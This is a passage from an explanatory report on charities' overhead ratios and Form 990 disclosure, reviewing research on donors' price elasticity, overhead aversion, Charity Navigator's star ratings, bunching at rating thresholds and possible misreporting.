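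Cost also puts donors off. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Outsourcing Cost of Impact Data Could Mean 13 Percent More Bang* describes an experiment in which nearly 2,000 US adults chose among ten hypothetical charities that aimed to save lives. Participants could buy data on each charity's impact per dollar, either from their own budget or from a fictitious partner's. The charity received whatever the two had left, so the data cost the charity the same either way. When the partner paid, the gifts had about 13% more impact on average. The choices were hypothetical, but the result gives some support to having someone other than the donor pay for information, as happens when the law requires every charity to file.

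### The price of giving

Surveys record what donors say they do. To find out whether the figures affect donations, economists have mostly compared charities' tax returns, using a measure from Weisbrod and Dominguez (1983), in *Demand for Collective Goods in Private Nonprofit Markets*. They define the price of giving as what it costs a donor to buy one dollar's worth of a charity's output:

price = (1 − *T*) / (1 − (*A* + *F*))

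*T* is the donor's marginal tax rate, and *A* and *F* are the shares of a donated dollar that go to administration and fundraising. In their example, a charity spends 40 cents of its last donated dollar on fundraising, and its donors deduct their gifts from income taxed at 30%. The price is 0.7 / 0.6, so a donor gives up about $1.17 of after-tax income for each extra dollar of program work. Ignoring tax, the price for the charity with the diabetes mailing is $1.25 when its program ratio is 80% and about $1.18 when relabelling raises the ratio to 85%.

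If donors care about price, donations should fall as the price rises. Economists measure this response as an elasticity. An elasticity of −1 means that donations are 1% lower when the price is 1% higher. Weisbrod and Dominguez estimated the elasticity from returns for 1973 to 1976 in seven fields, including libraries, hospitals and disease research. They had no data on administrative costs, so their price reflects only fundraising costs.

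Their preferred model gave elasticities between −0.07 and 0.01, which is almost no response. A simpler model, which treated each charity in each year as a separate organisation, gave −0.25 to −0.49. *Effects of the Price of Charitable Giving* (Meer, 2013) reports a range of −0.7 to −2.6 for the version they published in 1986. Because the estimates vary this much with the method, they are weak evidence that donors were reading the figures.

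One reason for the variation is that charities that raise more money also look more efficient. For example, if a famine makes the news and donations to a relief charity double while its fundraising budget stays the same, its fundraising cost per dollar raised falls by half.

| | Ordinary year | Famine year |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising costs | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Donations | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
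| Fundraising per dollar donated | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| Price of giving, ignoring tax | $1.25 | $1.11 |

The extra donations caused the price to fall, and no donor looked at it. But someone who saw only these figures could conclude that an 11% fall in price had doubled donations, an elasticity of about −6.

Weisbrod and Dominguez used the previous year's price because they assumed that donors respond to the latest figure they could have seen. The lag doesn't remove the problem, since a charity that was popular last year is usually still popular this year. Their equation also holds fundraising costs constant, so only last year's donations can change the price. The estimate may therefore reflect little more than the tendency of popular charities to stay popular. That would explain why the response nearly disappeared in the model that allowed for lasting differences between charities.

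Fundraising can also hide donors' dislike of high costs, because sending more appeals raises a charity's price but also brings in gifts. Weisbrod and Dominguez calculated that an extra dollar of fundraising brought in between $2 and $18, depending on the field.

Donors may also have no reason to care about this price. Richard Steinberg (1986) argued, according to Meer, that the usual ratio is an average, while a donor should want to know what one more gift will do. A charity that has set its fundraising budget sensibly will spend a small extra gift entirely on programs, whatever its ratio. Steinberg found no relationship between donations and the usual price, but he did find one between donations and the estimated return on an extra dollar of fundraising.

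### Later estimates

Later researchers disagreed about whether donors rewarded efficiency. Frumkin and Kim (2000), in *Is Efficiency Rewarded in the Contributions Marketplace?*, found no relationship between low reported administrative costs and donations over an 11-year period. Tinkelman and Mankaney (2007), in *When is Administrative Efficiency Associated With Charitable Donations?*, argued that such results came largely from the choice of charities, because many samples included organisations whose cost ratios were unreliable or of little use to donors. When they repeated earlier studies on established charities that depended on donations and reported more than trivial overhead, they generally found that higher administrative costs were associated with lower donations. This is consistent with donors using the ratio when it is informative, but the result does not describe charities in general.

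The largest pooled estimate comes from *Are Donors Sensitive to the Price of Giving?* (Hung, Lu and Hung, 2026), which combined 386 results from 52 studies. Of those results, 342 were negative. The average elasticity was −0.70, but the average correlation between price and donations was only −0.09, so price accounts for less than 1% of the variation in donations. Price seems to have a consistent effect, but a small one compared with everything else that determines how much a charity receives.

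A small effect can still matter to a manager. At an elasticity of −0.70, relabelling the diabetes mailing would raise donations by about 4%, or some $43,000 for a charity that receives $1 million. This assumes that the estimate reflects cause and effect, and pooling studies cannot remove a bias they share. The more advanced statistical models in the sample gave similar results to the basic ones, which is somewhat reassuring.

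Hung and colleagues also found that studies using more recent data reported stronger effects, as one would expect if the spread of online filings and ratings had made the figures easier to find. Foundations and other institutions appeared less sensitive to price than individuals, perhaps because foundations must pay out a share of their assets every year and their staff may know enough about charity finances to distrust a simple ratio. In a meta-analysis of overhead aversion, *Do donors penalize nonprofits with higher non-program costs?*, Hung, Hager and Tian (2023) similarly found that donors who use financial and program information are more likely to take the time to understand how a charity operates.

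Meer found a setting that avoids most of the bias. On DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers ask for classroom supplies, each request lists the goods and the charges added to them, such as shipping and payment processing. These charges raise the price of giving without paying for extra appeals, and teachers have very little control over them. A 10% higher price reduced a request's chance of full funding by about 3.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 70%. The price elasticity was between −0.8 and −2.

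Employees who give through workplace campaigns also see overhead figures when they choose a charity. IZA World of Labor's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* reports that when a charity's overhead ratio rose, these employees were less likely to give to it and gave smaller amounts. In both settings, someone had shown donors the cost. The results are good evidence that donors respond to a figure they can see, but they don't show how many would look one up in a Form 990.

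### Do donors see through inflated ratios?

A charity would gain nothing by inflating its ratio if donors ignored every unreliable one. Yetman and Yetman (2013), in *Do Donors Discount Low-Quality Accounting Information?*, tested whether a high ratio brings in less extra money when there are signs that the charity has inflated it. They found that the average donor discounted ratios only when charities had used the simplest and most visible methods. The obvious example is reporting no fundraising costs, and research cited in *The Role of Related Party Fundraising on the Relation Between Reporting Quality* found that donors do discount the ratio in that case.

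The timing of the discount is some of the best evidence that disclosure helps. Financial data on nonprofits became much more available in 1997 and 1998, and Yetman and Yetman found that donors discounted inflated ratios only after 1998. The timing matters because an inaccurate ratio should predict donations less well even if nobody notices the errors, and that effect should also have appeared before 1998, when there was no discount. Donors' response changed when the data became easier to get, although the average donor may have learned of suspicious accounts from a journalist or a watchdog rather than from the return itself.

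Yetman and Yetman also compared charities by how sophisticated their donors were, which they measured by the share of a charity's funds that came with restrictions on their use. More sophisticated donors applied larger discounts and also discounted ratios that charities had inflated by more complex methods. A large donor who attaches conditions to a gift has more reason to study the accounts and may be able to ask for details that the public return omits.

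Some charities report no fundraising costs because a related organisation raises their money, so donors have to be careful even with warning signs as obvious as a reported zero. Since 2008 the IRS has required charities to describe such relationships on Schedule R, an attachment to Form 990. *Related parties, financial reporting quality, and donations* (Balsam, Harris and Wong, 2025) used the schedule to test whether this disclosure was useful. An earlier paper on the same question, *The Role of Related Party Fundraising*, found that a reported zero affected donors' use of the ratio differently depending on whether a related organisation did the fundraising. At least some donations therefore seem to be based on a more careful reading than the ratio alone allows.

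A manager tempted to misreport has reason to avoid claiming zero fundraising costs, because doing so may now bring a smaller reward than it did before 1998. Reporting part of the travel budget or the payroll taxes as program spending probably still misleads ordinary donors.

### Putting overhead in front of donors

Experiments can separate donors' dislike of overhead from their reactions to other differences between charities. *How High Is Too High?* randomly assigned people to see a charity with overhead of 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%. Donations to human service charities fell substantially once overhead reached 35%, which is consistent with donors applying a rough cutoff.

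Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy (2014) asked whether donors object to overhead itself or to paying for it. In their field experiment with 40,000 potential donors, some people received an ordinary appeal. Others learned that the charity had already received a large initial gift, that it would use the gift to match new donations dollar for dollar, or that the gift had covered all the overhead, so every new dollar would go to the program.

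Donations were highest when the charity used the large gift to cover overhead. The share of people who gave was 80% higher than when the charity simply announced the gift, and 94% higher than when it used the gift to match donations. Total donations were 75% and 89% higher, respectively. Yet the charity was equally efficient in every group. It said the large gift paid for overhead and new donations paid for programs, but it could just as well have said the reverse. Many donors evidently cared which expense their own dollar paid for, and a program ratio doesn't measure that.

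In *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, Charles, Sloan and Schubert repeated the laboratory part of the work online with non-students and got a less clear result. Donations again fell as overhead rose when donors had to pay for it. When someone else had paid, people still gave less to a charity with 33% overhead, but the aversion disappeared at 67%. If donors only minded paying for overhead themselves, the aversion should have disappeared at both levels, and if they took overhead as a sign of bad management, 67% should have put them off more than 33%.

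In an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,032 people, Samahita and Lades (2021), in *The unintended side effects of regulating charities*, found that donors disliked unavoidable administrative expenses almost as much as other overhead. Reporting rules create such expenses, so the cost of complying with them may reduce a charity's donations.

In *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, published in Behavioral Scientist, an economist admits to the same instinct. The economist knows that only a gift's impact should matter, but would still feel bad walking past the charity's chief executive in first class on the way to an economy seat.

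Donors may look up a ratio without acting on it. *An Experimental Examination of US Individual Donors' Information Needs and Use* reports an internet experiment in which people looked up program and fundraising ratios, but the amounts they gave did not correlate significantly with the ratios they found.

Linda Parsons tested financial information in real appeals for the People With AIDS Coalition in Houston. According to Reinstein's review of such experiments, *Analytical (impact) information → generosity*, some letters included favourable spending ratios, some described the charity's services and accomplishments, some did both, and some did neither. Among people who had given before, adding only the ratios raised the odds of a donation by 180%. For example, if 5% would have given without the ratios, about 13% would give with them. The other estimates were mostly statistically insignificant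 and very imprecise, so the experiment was probably too small to show which kind of information works better. It also tested only favourable information. A charity with poor ratios would not put them in its letters, but mandated disclosure is meant to inform its donors too.

### Adding evidence of impact

Overhead would matter less if donors responded to evidence of what a charity achieves. *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2014) tested this with Freedom from Hunger, a US charity that advises lenders to the poor in developing countries. In 2007 and 2008, the charity sent 34,673 letters to 21,643 previous donors. The control letters told the story of one woman the charity had helped. The other letters kept most of the story but added a passage about scientific studies of the charity's programs.

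On average, the evidence made no clear difference to giving. About 14% of people gave, and the estimated effect on that share was close to zero, with a standard error of less than one percentage point. The effect on the amount given is less certain. The estimated increase was $2.35 on an average of $14.17 per letter, but its standard error was $1.98, and the increase disappeared when the researchers limited the influence of a few very large gifts.

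The average concealed opposite reactions. People whose previous gifts had been large became more likely to give when they read about the research, and people whose previous gifts had been small became less likely. Karlan and Wood explain this with a model in which a donor's satisfaction is

*c* + *β* · *A*(*γg*) + (1 − *β*) · *e* · *W*(*g*)

Here *c* is what the donor has left to spend and *g* is the gift. *A* is the satisfaction of doing good, which depends on how effective the donor thinks the charity is (*γ*), and *β* is the weight the donor puts on doing good. *W* is the "warm glow" of giving, which depends on the donor's emotional connection to the charity (*e*). Scientific evidence can raise *γ* and lower *e* at the same time. A donor with a high *β* may then give more, while a donor with a low *β* gives less or stops.

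The model fits the results, but Reinstein points out that the researchers had not registered the split between large and small donors in advance. The evidence also replaced part of the emotional story in the letters, so small donors might have reacted to losing the story rather than to the science. The added text stated that the program worked but not how much good a dollar did, so the experiment tested a scientific endorsement more than a figure donors could use to compare charities.

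Other experiments give little reason to expect a large response. Reinstein and Robin Bergh ran six experiments that varied information about efficiency and effectiveness, and found no effect on donations. In a hypothetical-choice study by Mulesky, also in the review, participants divided $100 between a described charity and another one. Telling them that the described charity saved a life for every $2,000 it spent did not significantly increase its share, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gain. An unrealistic claim of $150 per life did increase the share. If donors expect unrealistically low costs, a truthful figure may raise no more money than no figure at all.

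Tian, Hung and Frumkin found that high-overhead charities could significantly increase contributions by giving donors information about their performance and transparency. Some donors seem to use overhead as a substitute for better evidence and to rely on it less when they have other information.

### Why overhead gets so much weight

Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, proposed that people give an attribute more weight when it is easier to evaluate. Suppose one charity spends 10% on overhead and saves a life for every $6,000 of total spending, while another spends 40% on overhead and saves a life for every $3,000. A donor who sees only the first charity can tell that 10% is low, since overhead can run from 0 to 100%, but most people don't know whether $6,000 is a good price for saving a life. A donor who sees both charities can tell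 that the second saves twice as many lives for the same money.

In four studies, Caviola and colleagues found the pattern this explanation predicts. People who saw a single charity strongly preferred low overhead but not high cost-effectiveness. When they could compare two charities, they gave more to the one that saved more lives for the money, regardless of overhead (Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog). *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (Spiteri, 2022) repeated the first study with charities for people and for animals and found the same reversal.

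These results suggest that many donors want impact but judge charities by overhead when they cannot judge impact. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to measure value for money, but in the example above, the charity with four times the overhead ratio saves twice as many lives.

Form 990 does little to help such donors, because it reports every charity's overhead in the same format but has no standard measure of what the programs achieved. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does compare impact per dollar, but it typically recommended three to ten charities a year when Karlan and Wood wrote. For almost all other charities, a donor who compares two returns can tell which charity spent more on overhead but not which did more good.

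## What do watchdog ratings change?

Few donors read a charity's Form 990, but many look at its star rating. Charity Navigator, founded in 2001, is the most widely used rater of US charities. *Navigating the Notches* (Mayo, 2021) reports that the rater's website had 8.5 million users in 2019, about 5% of all Americans who give. Charity Navigator gives each charity up to four stars, a rating that is easy to understand but based mostly on figures the charity itself reported in its tax return.

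### How a tax return became a star

Under the method Charity Navigator introduced in June 2016, every rated charity had two scores out of 100. The financial score, *F*, was the sum of seven measures worth up to 10 points each, plus 30 points. Four measures covered the shares of spending that went to programs, administration and fundraising, and the cost of raising a dollar. The other three were working capital, liabilities as a share of assets, and growth in program spending. The accountability score, *A*, started at 100, and a charity lost points for each of 17 criteria it failed to meet, such as having a conflict-of-interest policy. Charity Navigator checked 12 of these criteria on Form 990 and the other five on the charity's website.

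It then combined the two scores:

overall score = 100 − √(((100 − *F*)² + (100 − *A*)²) / 2)

The formula squares each score's distance from 100 before averaging, so one large shortfall lowers a charity's overall score more than two moderate ones. A charity needed 90 for four stars, 80 for three, 70 for two and 55 for one.

| Financial score (*F*) | Accountability score (*A*) | Overall score | Stars |
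|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 97 | 89.2 | 3 |
| 86.5 | 97 | 90.2 | 4 |
| 91 | 91 | 91.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 82 | 87.3 | 3 |

The first two rows differ by only 1.5 points on the financial score. Charity Navigator scored the program ratio on a continuous scale, so a charity could gain that much from a slightly higher ratio. It scored the administrative share in steps of 2.5 points, so moving up one step would take the charity in the first row to 90.9.

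The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *27% of Groups Scored by Charity Navigator Will See Ratings Change* (2016) reports that a program ratio of 85% earned full marks on that measure, although Mayo notes that the standard varied by field, from 83% for museums to 92% for food banks. The charity with the diabetes mailing could therefore earn full marks by relabelling it. Charity Navigator averaged the ratio over three years, so the charity would have to relabel its mailings three years in a row to get the full benefit.

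As a defence against bad data, Charity Navigator refused to rate charities that reported less than 1% of their spending as fundraising, or less than 1% as administration, in any of the last three years. This rule excluded charities with implausible zeros, but not those that shifted only part of a cost to another category. Between 2017 and 2019, 39% of rated charities had four stars and 46% had three, so for most of them the threshold that mattered was the score of 90 that separated three stars from four.

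### What Charity Navigator measures now

Charity Navigator has gradually given overhead less weight. Before June 2016, a charity with any administrative expenses could not get a perfect score (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2016). In 2020 Charity Navigator announced a second system, Encompass, which scored many more charities from 0 to 100. *Revamped Charity Navigator scoring will push for more transparency* (Beasley, 2022) reported that Charity Navigator would merge Encompass with its star ratings in November 2022. In September 2023, its financial measures stopped counting the shares of spending that went to administration and fundraising, along with growth in program spending.

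Charity Navigator kept the program ratio but lowered the target from 85% to 70%, explaining that higher program spending does not always lead to greater impact. According to its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), Charity Navigator itself spent 75.3% of its budget on programs in the year to June 2025, which would meet the new target but not the old one. The lower target also weakens the incentive to misreport. The charity with the diabetes mailing is above 70% whether it reports 80% or 85%, so it should gain nothing on this measure by relabelling.

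Charity Navigator's *Giving with Confidence* (2026) describes the latest version of its rating system, introduced in spring 2026. The system has 49 metrics in ten areas, grouped under four "beacons": accountability and finance, impact and measurement, leadership and planning, and culture and compensation. A charity still needs a score of 90 for four stars, but the thresholds are now 75 for three stars, 60 for two and 50 for one.

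For nearly all charities, though, the star rating still summarises a tax return. Of the 242,627 charities with ratings in June 2025, Charity Navigator had scored 242,179 on accountability and finance but only 9,784, or 4%, on impact. The missing scores can mislead donors. After the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii, Charity Navigator promoted 26 four-star charities working on relief, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *With 200,000 Nonprofits Rated, the New Charity Navigator Aims High, Falls Short* (2023). Sixteen had earned their stars on finance and accountability alone, and Charity Navigator had assessed only four for impact. One of the four, the American Red Cross, got its top impact score entirely from its blood-donation program.

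Missing scores can also hurt a charity. Operation Freedom Paws, which matches service dogs with veterans, had two stars from Charity Navigator in 2023 because it had too few independent board members and no outside audit. Its surveys of clients suggested good results, but Charity Navigator did not accept them and had no way to rate the impact of that kind of work.

The new version includes a tool that should produce more impact ratings. According to Charity Navigator's *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026), a charity enters a program's outcomes and budget, and the tool calculates the cost per outcome. The charity must label each figure as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement, and guesses count for less. Reviewers may suggest improvements, but the charity supplies the figures. In an article for The Conversation, Mayo warns that charities may shift towards whatever is easiest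 to measure, as the multitask model also predicts.

Charity Navigator's expansion from rating about 9,000 charities to more than 240,000 probably made its average rating less reliable. It describes Form 990 as prepared from professionally audited statements and signed under oath, but many small charities have no audit, and small organisations had the worst record in the telemarketing study. Charity Navigator's listed eligibility rules also no longer include the 1% minimum for fundraising and administration.

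### Do donors follow the stars?

Estimates of how an extra star affects donations range from no effect to a 39% increase. Yörük (2016), in *Charity Ratings*, attributes the 39% estimate to Gordon and colleagues, who studied 405 charities. Other researchers found that charities with the top rating from another watchdog received 16% more in donations than those with the lowest. Such comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of ratings, because a good manager may improve both a charity's finances and its fundraising.

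At the other extreme, Prakash and Szper found that changes in ratings tended not to affect giving to charities in Washington State between 2004 and 2007. Their sample was only 90 nonprofits according to their abstract, or 51 according to Yörük. Even 90 nonprofits over four years provide only 360 observations. Mayo used 16,272 observations to estimate the effect of a fourth star, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With equally noisy data, 360 observations would give a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the Washington study could easily have missed an effect of 5% or even 15%.

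Prakash and Szper also interviewed ten of the charities, and the interviews are more informative than the statistics. The charities believed that donors judged them by familiarity, word of mouth and visibility in the community.

Yörük tried to separate the effect of the stars from the effect of good management by comparing charities just above and just below the cutoff for each star rating. A charity that scores 90.1 is probably much like one that scores 89.9, but it has an extra star. Using ratings of 5,400 charities from 2007 to 2010, he found that an extra star had a small and often statistically insignificant effect on donations overall, but raised them by 19.5% for relatively small charities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Better Ratings Help Small Charities but Not Big Ones* (2016) puts the gain at about $353,000 on average for charities with less than $8.5 million in assets. Yörük's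 explanation is that donors already have an opinion of the Salvation Army but need help judging a charity they have never heard of.

This method works only if charities cannot choose which side of a rating cutoff they fall on. If skilled managers can push a score from 89.9 to 90.1 and are also good at raising money, the estimated effect of the star will include the effect of their skill. Mayo found signs of this sorting at the cutoffs, and so looked for charities whose stars had changed for a reason outside their control.

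Charity Navigator changed its rating method in June 2016, and almost overnight 19% of rated charities gained a star and 8% lost one. It had recalculated the scores partly from past years' returns, which the charities could no longer change. Mayo compared charities that went from three stars to four with charities that stayed at three, and found that the fourth star raised donations by about 6%. Going from two stars to three raised them by about 8%. The published version of the study, *Navigating the Notches* (Mayo, 2025), also reports the 6% figure.

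It is less clear which charities benefit most. In the 2021 draft, the smallest tenth of charities gained 11% from a fourth star, but Mayo reports in The Conversation that larger charities gained more than average.

The 6% estimate may be too high. Averaging over three years helped charities whose latest year had been worse than the previous two, and donations can recover from a bad year regardless of the rating. This is less of a concern because Mayo found that the two groups had received similar contributions before the change. The effect also seems large for the size of Charity Navigator's audience. If its users supplied 5% of a charity's donations, they would have to more than double their gifts to raise the total by 6%. But the stars may reach other donors through charities' advertising, and they may influence foundations or government agencies, whose grants Mayo counts as contributions.

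Charities that fell from four stars to three did not seem to lose donations. Mayo estimated a fall of 0.2%, but with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so a loss of 5% is still possible. Mayo suggests that existing donors may not go back to check a rating, or that charities may have persuaded them to ignore the change. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Charity Navigator would help by adding a note to the profiles of charities that lost their fourth star, explaining that the rating method had changed. Donations might fall more when a charity loses a star because its own performance has worsened.

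A charity's first rating seems to matter more than later changes. Charity Navigator first rated charities at different times and in random order, which let Grant (2021), in *Does the introduction of ratings reduce giving?*, compare donations before and after a first rating. Donations fell by 5% to 9% on average. They were stable for four-star charities and fell more with each star below that, by 12% to 14% for one-star charities. The difference between four-star and one-star charities averages a little over 4% per star, which is not far from Mayo's estimate.

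The fall suggests that donors had thought more highly of unrated charities than the ratings justified. Players in the laboratory test of unravelling were too trusting in the same way. The fall also means that ratings do not simply move money from bad charities to good ones. Grant puts the annual loss to rated charities at about $2 billion, but it is unclear how much of that money donors gave elsewhere. *Collective reputations* (Grant and Potoski, 2013) found that donations to a charity also rose and fell with the ratings of similar charities.

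In a laboratory experiment, knowing a charity well affected students' choices more than a good rating did. Brown, Meer and Williams (2014), in *Social Distance and Quality Ratings in Charity Choice*, asked 414 students to choose one of ten charities and then earn money, some of which they could give away. Some students saw which charities had three or four stars from Charity Navigator, or which ones a Texas workplace giving campaign had approved. If students had chosen at random, each charity would have had a 10% chance of being picked. A good rating raised that chance by 3.4 percentage points, or by 2.3 points once the researchers allowed for how well students knew each charity. Knowing the charity well raised it by about 17 points. The estimated effect of ratings on the amount given was too imprecise to interpret.

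### How charities respond to the lines

Since donors respond mainly to the stars, a charity has most to gain from earning another one. Mayo found that one more point on the underlying score was associated with 0.8% more in donations if the charity's star rating stayed the same, and almost 8% more if it rose. These are simple correlations, but they show why a charity with 89 points, just short of another star, would work harder for the next point than one with 82. Private indices that score AI companies could create the same incentive if they publish grades instead of continuous scores.

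If charities aim for a cutoff score, unusually many should score just above it and unusually few just below, a pattern economists call bunching. Mayo counted 6,697 ratings with scores between 89 and 90 and 7,644 between 90 and 91, or 14% more. The counts cover 2002 to 2019, excluding the two years when the method changed.

To measure the response, Mayo had to estimate what the scores would have looked like without stars, in four steps:

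1. Count the charities in narrow bins, each 0.2 points wide.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the bins close to the line.
3. Use the curve to estimate how many charities are missing below the line and how many extra there are above it, and adjust the range until the two numbers match.
4. Divide the number of extra charities by the height of the curve near the line.

For example, if the curve predicts 50 charities in each bin near the line, and there are 100 more than predicted just above the line, the average charity has moved up by two bins.

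Mayo concluded that scores near the four-star line were about two points higher than they would otherwise have been. A charity would have to halve its administrative spending to gain that much through administrative cuts alone, a comparison that also appears in the published abstract.

But this estimate is hard to reconcile with the raw counts. With roughly 7,000 ratings per point near the line, an average shift of two points would require about 14,000 extra ratings just above it, and there were only 7,644 ratings in total between 90 and 91. The calculation described in the draft gives the shift as a number of bins, and two bins are only 0.4 points. Charities almost certainly did respond to the line, but their average response may have been much smaller than Mayo's figure.

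The pattern of bunching suggests that charities were responding to the star ratings. Bunching was strong among food banks, housing charities and human service charities, which offer similar services and compete for the same donors, and absent among medical and arts charities. It weakened when the rating method changed in 2016 and became sharper again as charities got used to the new one. Charities most dependent on donations bunched more at the four-star threshold. The earlier study that found no bunching at a watchdog's threshold used returns from 2001, before the star ratings existed.

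Charities also focused on their finances. Financial scores clustered just above 90, but accountability scores clustered at 89, which means many charities accepted losing 11 points when they could have adopted another policy or posted another document on their website.

Homonoff, Spreen and St.Clair (2019), in *Balance Sheet Insolvency and Contribution Revenue in Public Charities*, found similar behaviour at a threshold that no watchdog sets. Charities bunched just above zero net assets, the point of insolvency, even though creditors cannot force an insolvent charity into bankruptcy. The bunching was greater among charities that relied more on donations.

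### Real savings or relabelled costs?

Donors benefit if a charity reaches a score of 90 by cutting waste, but not if it does so by relabelling a mailing. An earlier article, *Playing to the Test*, found that ratings affect how nonprofits report their finances on Form 990. Mayo used two main tests to try to measure how much of this response was misreporting.

The first test uses wages, which a charity has little reason to misstate. If a charity moves overhead into the program column, wages fall as a share of program spending but stay the same as a share of total spending. In Mayo's illustration, the share of program spending is 1.2 times the share of total spending among unrated arts charities. A rated arts charity that spends $1,000,000, half of it on wages, should therefore have wages equal to about 60% of its program spending (1.2 × 50%). If it reports $900,000 of program spending, the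 share is only 56%, which suggests that it has moved some overhead into programs.

About 19% of rated charities were more than one standard deviation below the expected figure. In a normal distribution, 16% would be that low by chance, and Mayo argues that the share expected by chance is lower here because the data are skewed. In the food sector, 75% of charities were at least slightly below the expected figure.

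This is weak evidence of misreporting. For any one charity, dividing the first ratio by the second cancels out the wages and leaves total spending divided by program spending. The test is therefore close to a test of whether rated charities report higher program ratios than similar unrated ones, which they might do because they are better run. A charity that cut its office costs and spent the savings on programs in the same year would also look like one that had relabelled office costs as program spending. When Mayo followed newly rated charities, the wage ratio moved in the expected direction, but the change was small and statistically insignificant.

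The second test uses charities that report total expenses lower than the sum of the line items, or total revenue that is higher. Honest mistakes should be as common below the four-star threshold as above it, but these charities bunched strongly just above it. When Mayo recalculated their scores from the correct totals, the cluster moved below the threshold, and some charities with four stars should have had three.

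The arithmetic test is better evidence, but the errors it finds explain only a small part of the response. Mayo estimates that they account for at least 2% of the bunching at the four-star line between 2017 and 2019. The rest is a mix of real savings, favourable but legal ways of dividing joint costs, and relabelling that neither test can detect. In the draft, Mayo says that misreporting was not widespread and may not always have been deliberate.

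Many charities did not try to earn the fourth star. Mayo calculated that half of the 589 charities within reach of it would have gained more in donations from the star than they would have lost by cutting enough fundraising to earn it. These charities may not have known this, or may have thought the fundraising was worth keeping.

### What the pursuit of low overhead may have cost

A charity that improves its ratio by spending less on computers or staff training may do worse work. *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Lecy and Searing, 2014) describes how competition could make this worse over time. One charity reports lower overhead, whether through real cuts or creative accounting. Donors come to expect that level from other charities, which then have to match it, and the level donors expect falls again. Gregory and Howard, who popularised the idea in 2009, compared it to a prisoner's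 dilemma. Charities would be better off if they all spent enough on administration, but each has a reason to spend less than its rivals.

Before 2014, most of the evidence was anecdotal. Lecy and Searing tested the idea on large samples of Forms 990 from 1985 to 2007, expecting to find that average overhead fell over that period.

| Average share of spending | 1985 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | 19.1% | 15.3% |
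| Fundraising | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Total overhead | 20.9% | 18.3% |

For a charity with a budget of $1 million, the fall in overhead is $26,000 a year. Lecy and Searing found the decline in every field they examined. They also compared charities of similar size in 1998 and 2003, using nearly all the returns filed, and found that overhead had fallen among most of those with revenues above $100,000, so the decline was not just the result of a changing sample.

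Staff wages and professional fees fell as a share of spending, while executive pay rose. Professional fees include payments to outside accountants, whose clients tend to file more accurate returns. Pressure to cut overhead may therefore have made the reported overhead figures less reliable, although some charities may have hired their own accountants instead.

The data fit the theory only in part. Lecy and Searing could not tell how much of the decline was real and how much was a change in reporting. Cheaper office technology could also have lowered administrative costs without leaving charities short of what they needed. The timing does not suggest that Charity Navigator's star ratings caused the decline. In 2001, before the first ratings, average overhead adjusted for size and field was already 2.6 percentage points below its 1985 level. It reached its lowest point in 2003, at 3.0 points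 below, and had risen slightly by 2007. If the cycle reinforces itself, the decline should have continued as ratings became more popular.

Low overhead seems to carry some risk. Lecy and Searing cite research in which the fifth of nonprofits with the lowest administrative costs were more vulnerable to financial shocks. They also cite a survey in which 44% of nonprofits with government contracts said the payments did not cover the full cost of the service. Such a charity has to find the money for its administration elsewhere or do without.

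In 2014, Lecy and Searing found no solid research linking low overhead to better results. The link is hard to study because well-run charities tend to do many things well at once, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of their overhead, and because the damage from neglected systems may take years to appear. Overhead is typically low among very small charities, which rely on volunteers. It rises as charities hire professional staff, until revenue reaches about $550,000, and then slowly declines. A single cutoff would therefore penalise charities for being at a stage of growth when overhead is typically high.

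The watchdogs came to accept much of this criticism. In 2013 Ken Berger, then head of Charity Navigator, co-signed a public letter against the "overhead myth", part of a campaign with GuideStar, a site that publishes charities' returns. Campaigners wanted donors to ask what good results cost instead of how little a charity could spend on overhead. But Charity Navigator took three more years to stop withholding a perfect score from charities with administrative expenses, and ten to remove the administrative share from its ratings.

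### Ratios as a screen for extreme cases

One argument for keeping some kind of ratio is that charity managers have less reason to cut costs than business owners do. A business owner can keep whatever the business saves by cutting waste, but a charity's managers cannot take its surplus home. Mayo argues that ratings partly make up for this by bringing more donations to thrifty charities.

The ratio is also much more informative at the extremes than in the middle. A charity with a program ratio of 85% spends only about 6% more per dollar on its programs than one with a ratio of 80%, and differences in how well the programs work can easily outweigh that. A charity with a ratio of 10% spends one-eighth as much per dollar on its programs as the charity at 80%, so its programs would have to be eight times as effective to make up the difference.

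Lecy and Searing describe the Cancer Fund of America, which spent more than two-thirds of its budget on fundraising and 13 times as much on salaries for the founder's family as on programs. Donors can rule out a charity like that without an impact study. When Charity Navigator changed its method in 2016, two charities, the Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund and the National Police Defense Foundation, each lost two stars. The Chronicle of Philanthropy attributes both downgrades to low program ratios.

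A 70% threshold suits this purpose better than an 85% threshold because it rejects the worst cases without rewarding every small reduction in overhead. But it can reject only charities whose returns show the problem. Research that Lecy and Searing cite found that watchdogs guard well against gross inefficiency but not against the most common kinds of fraud.

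## Do regulators and journalists act on charity filings?

A single official or reporter who reads a Form 990 closely can expose a bad charity, but needs time and a reason to pick that return out of hundreds of thousands.

### How many returns the authorities check

The IRS examined 666 returns in the Form 990 series in the 2024 fiscal year, according to MinistryWatch, which monitors Christian charities. *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that the number rose by 33% in 2025, which makes it about 890. Charity Navigator alone rates more than 240,000 charities from their returns, so the IRS examined fewer than 0.4% of returns. The true share is much lower. Hundley and Taggart's *America's Worst Charities* puts the number of tax-exempt organisations at roughly 1.6 million in 2013, and 890 is about 0.06% of that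 total.

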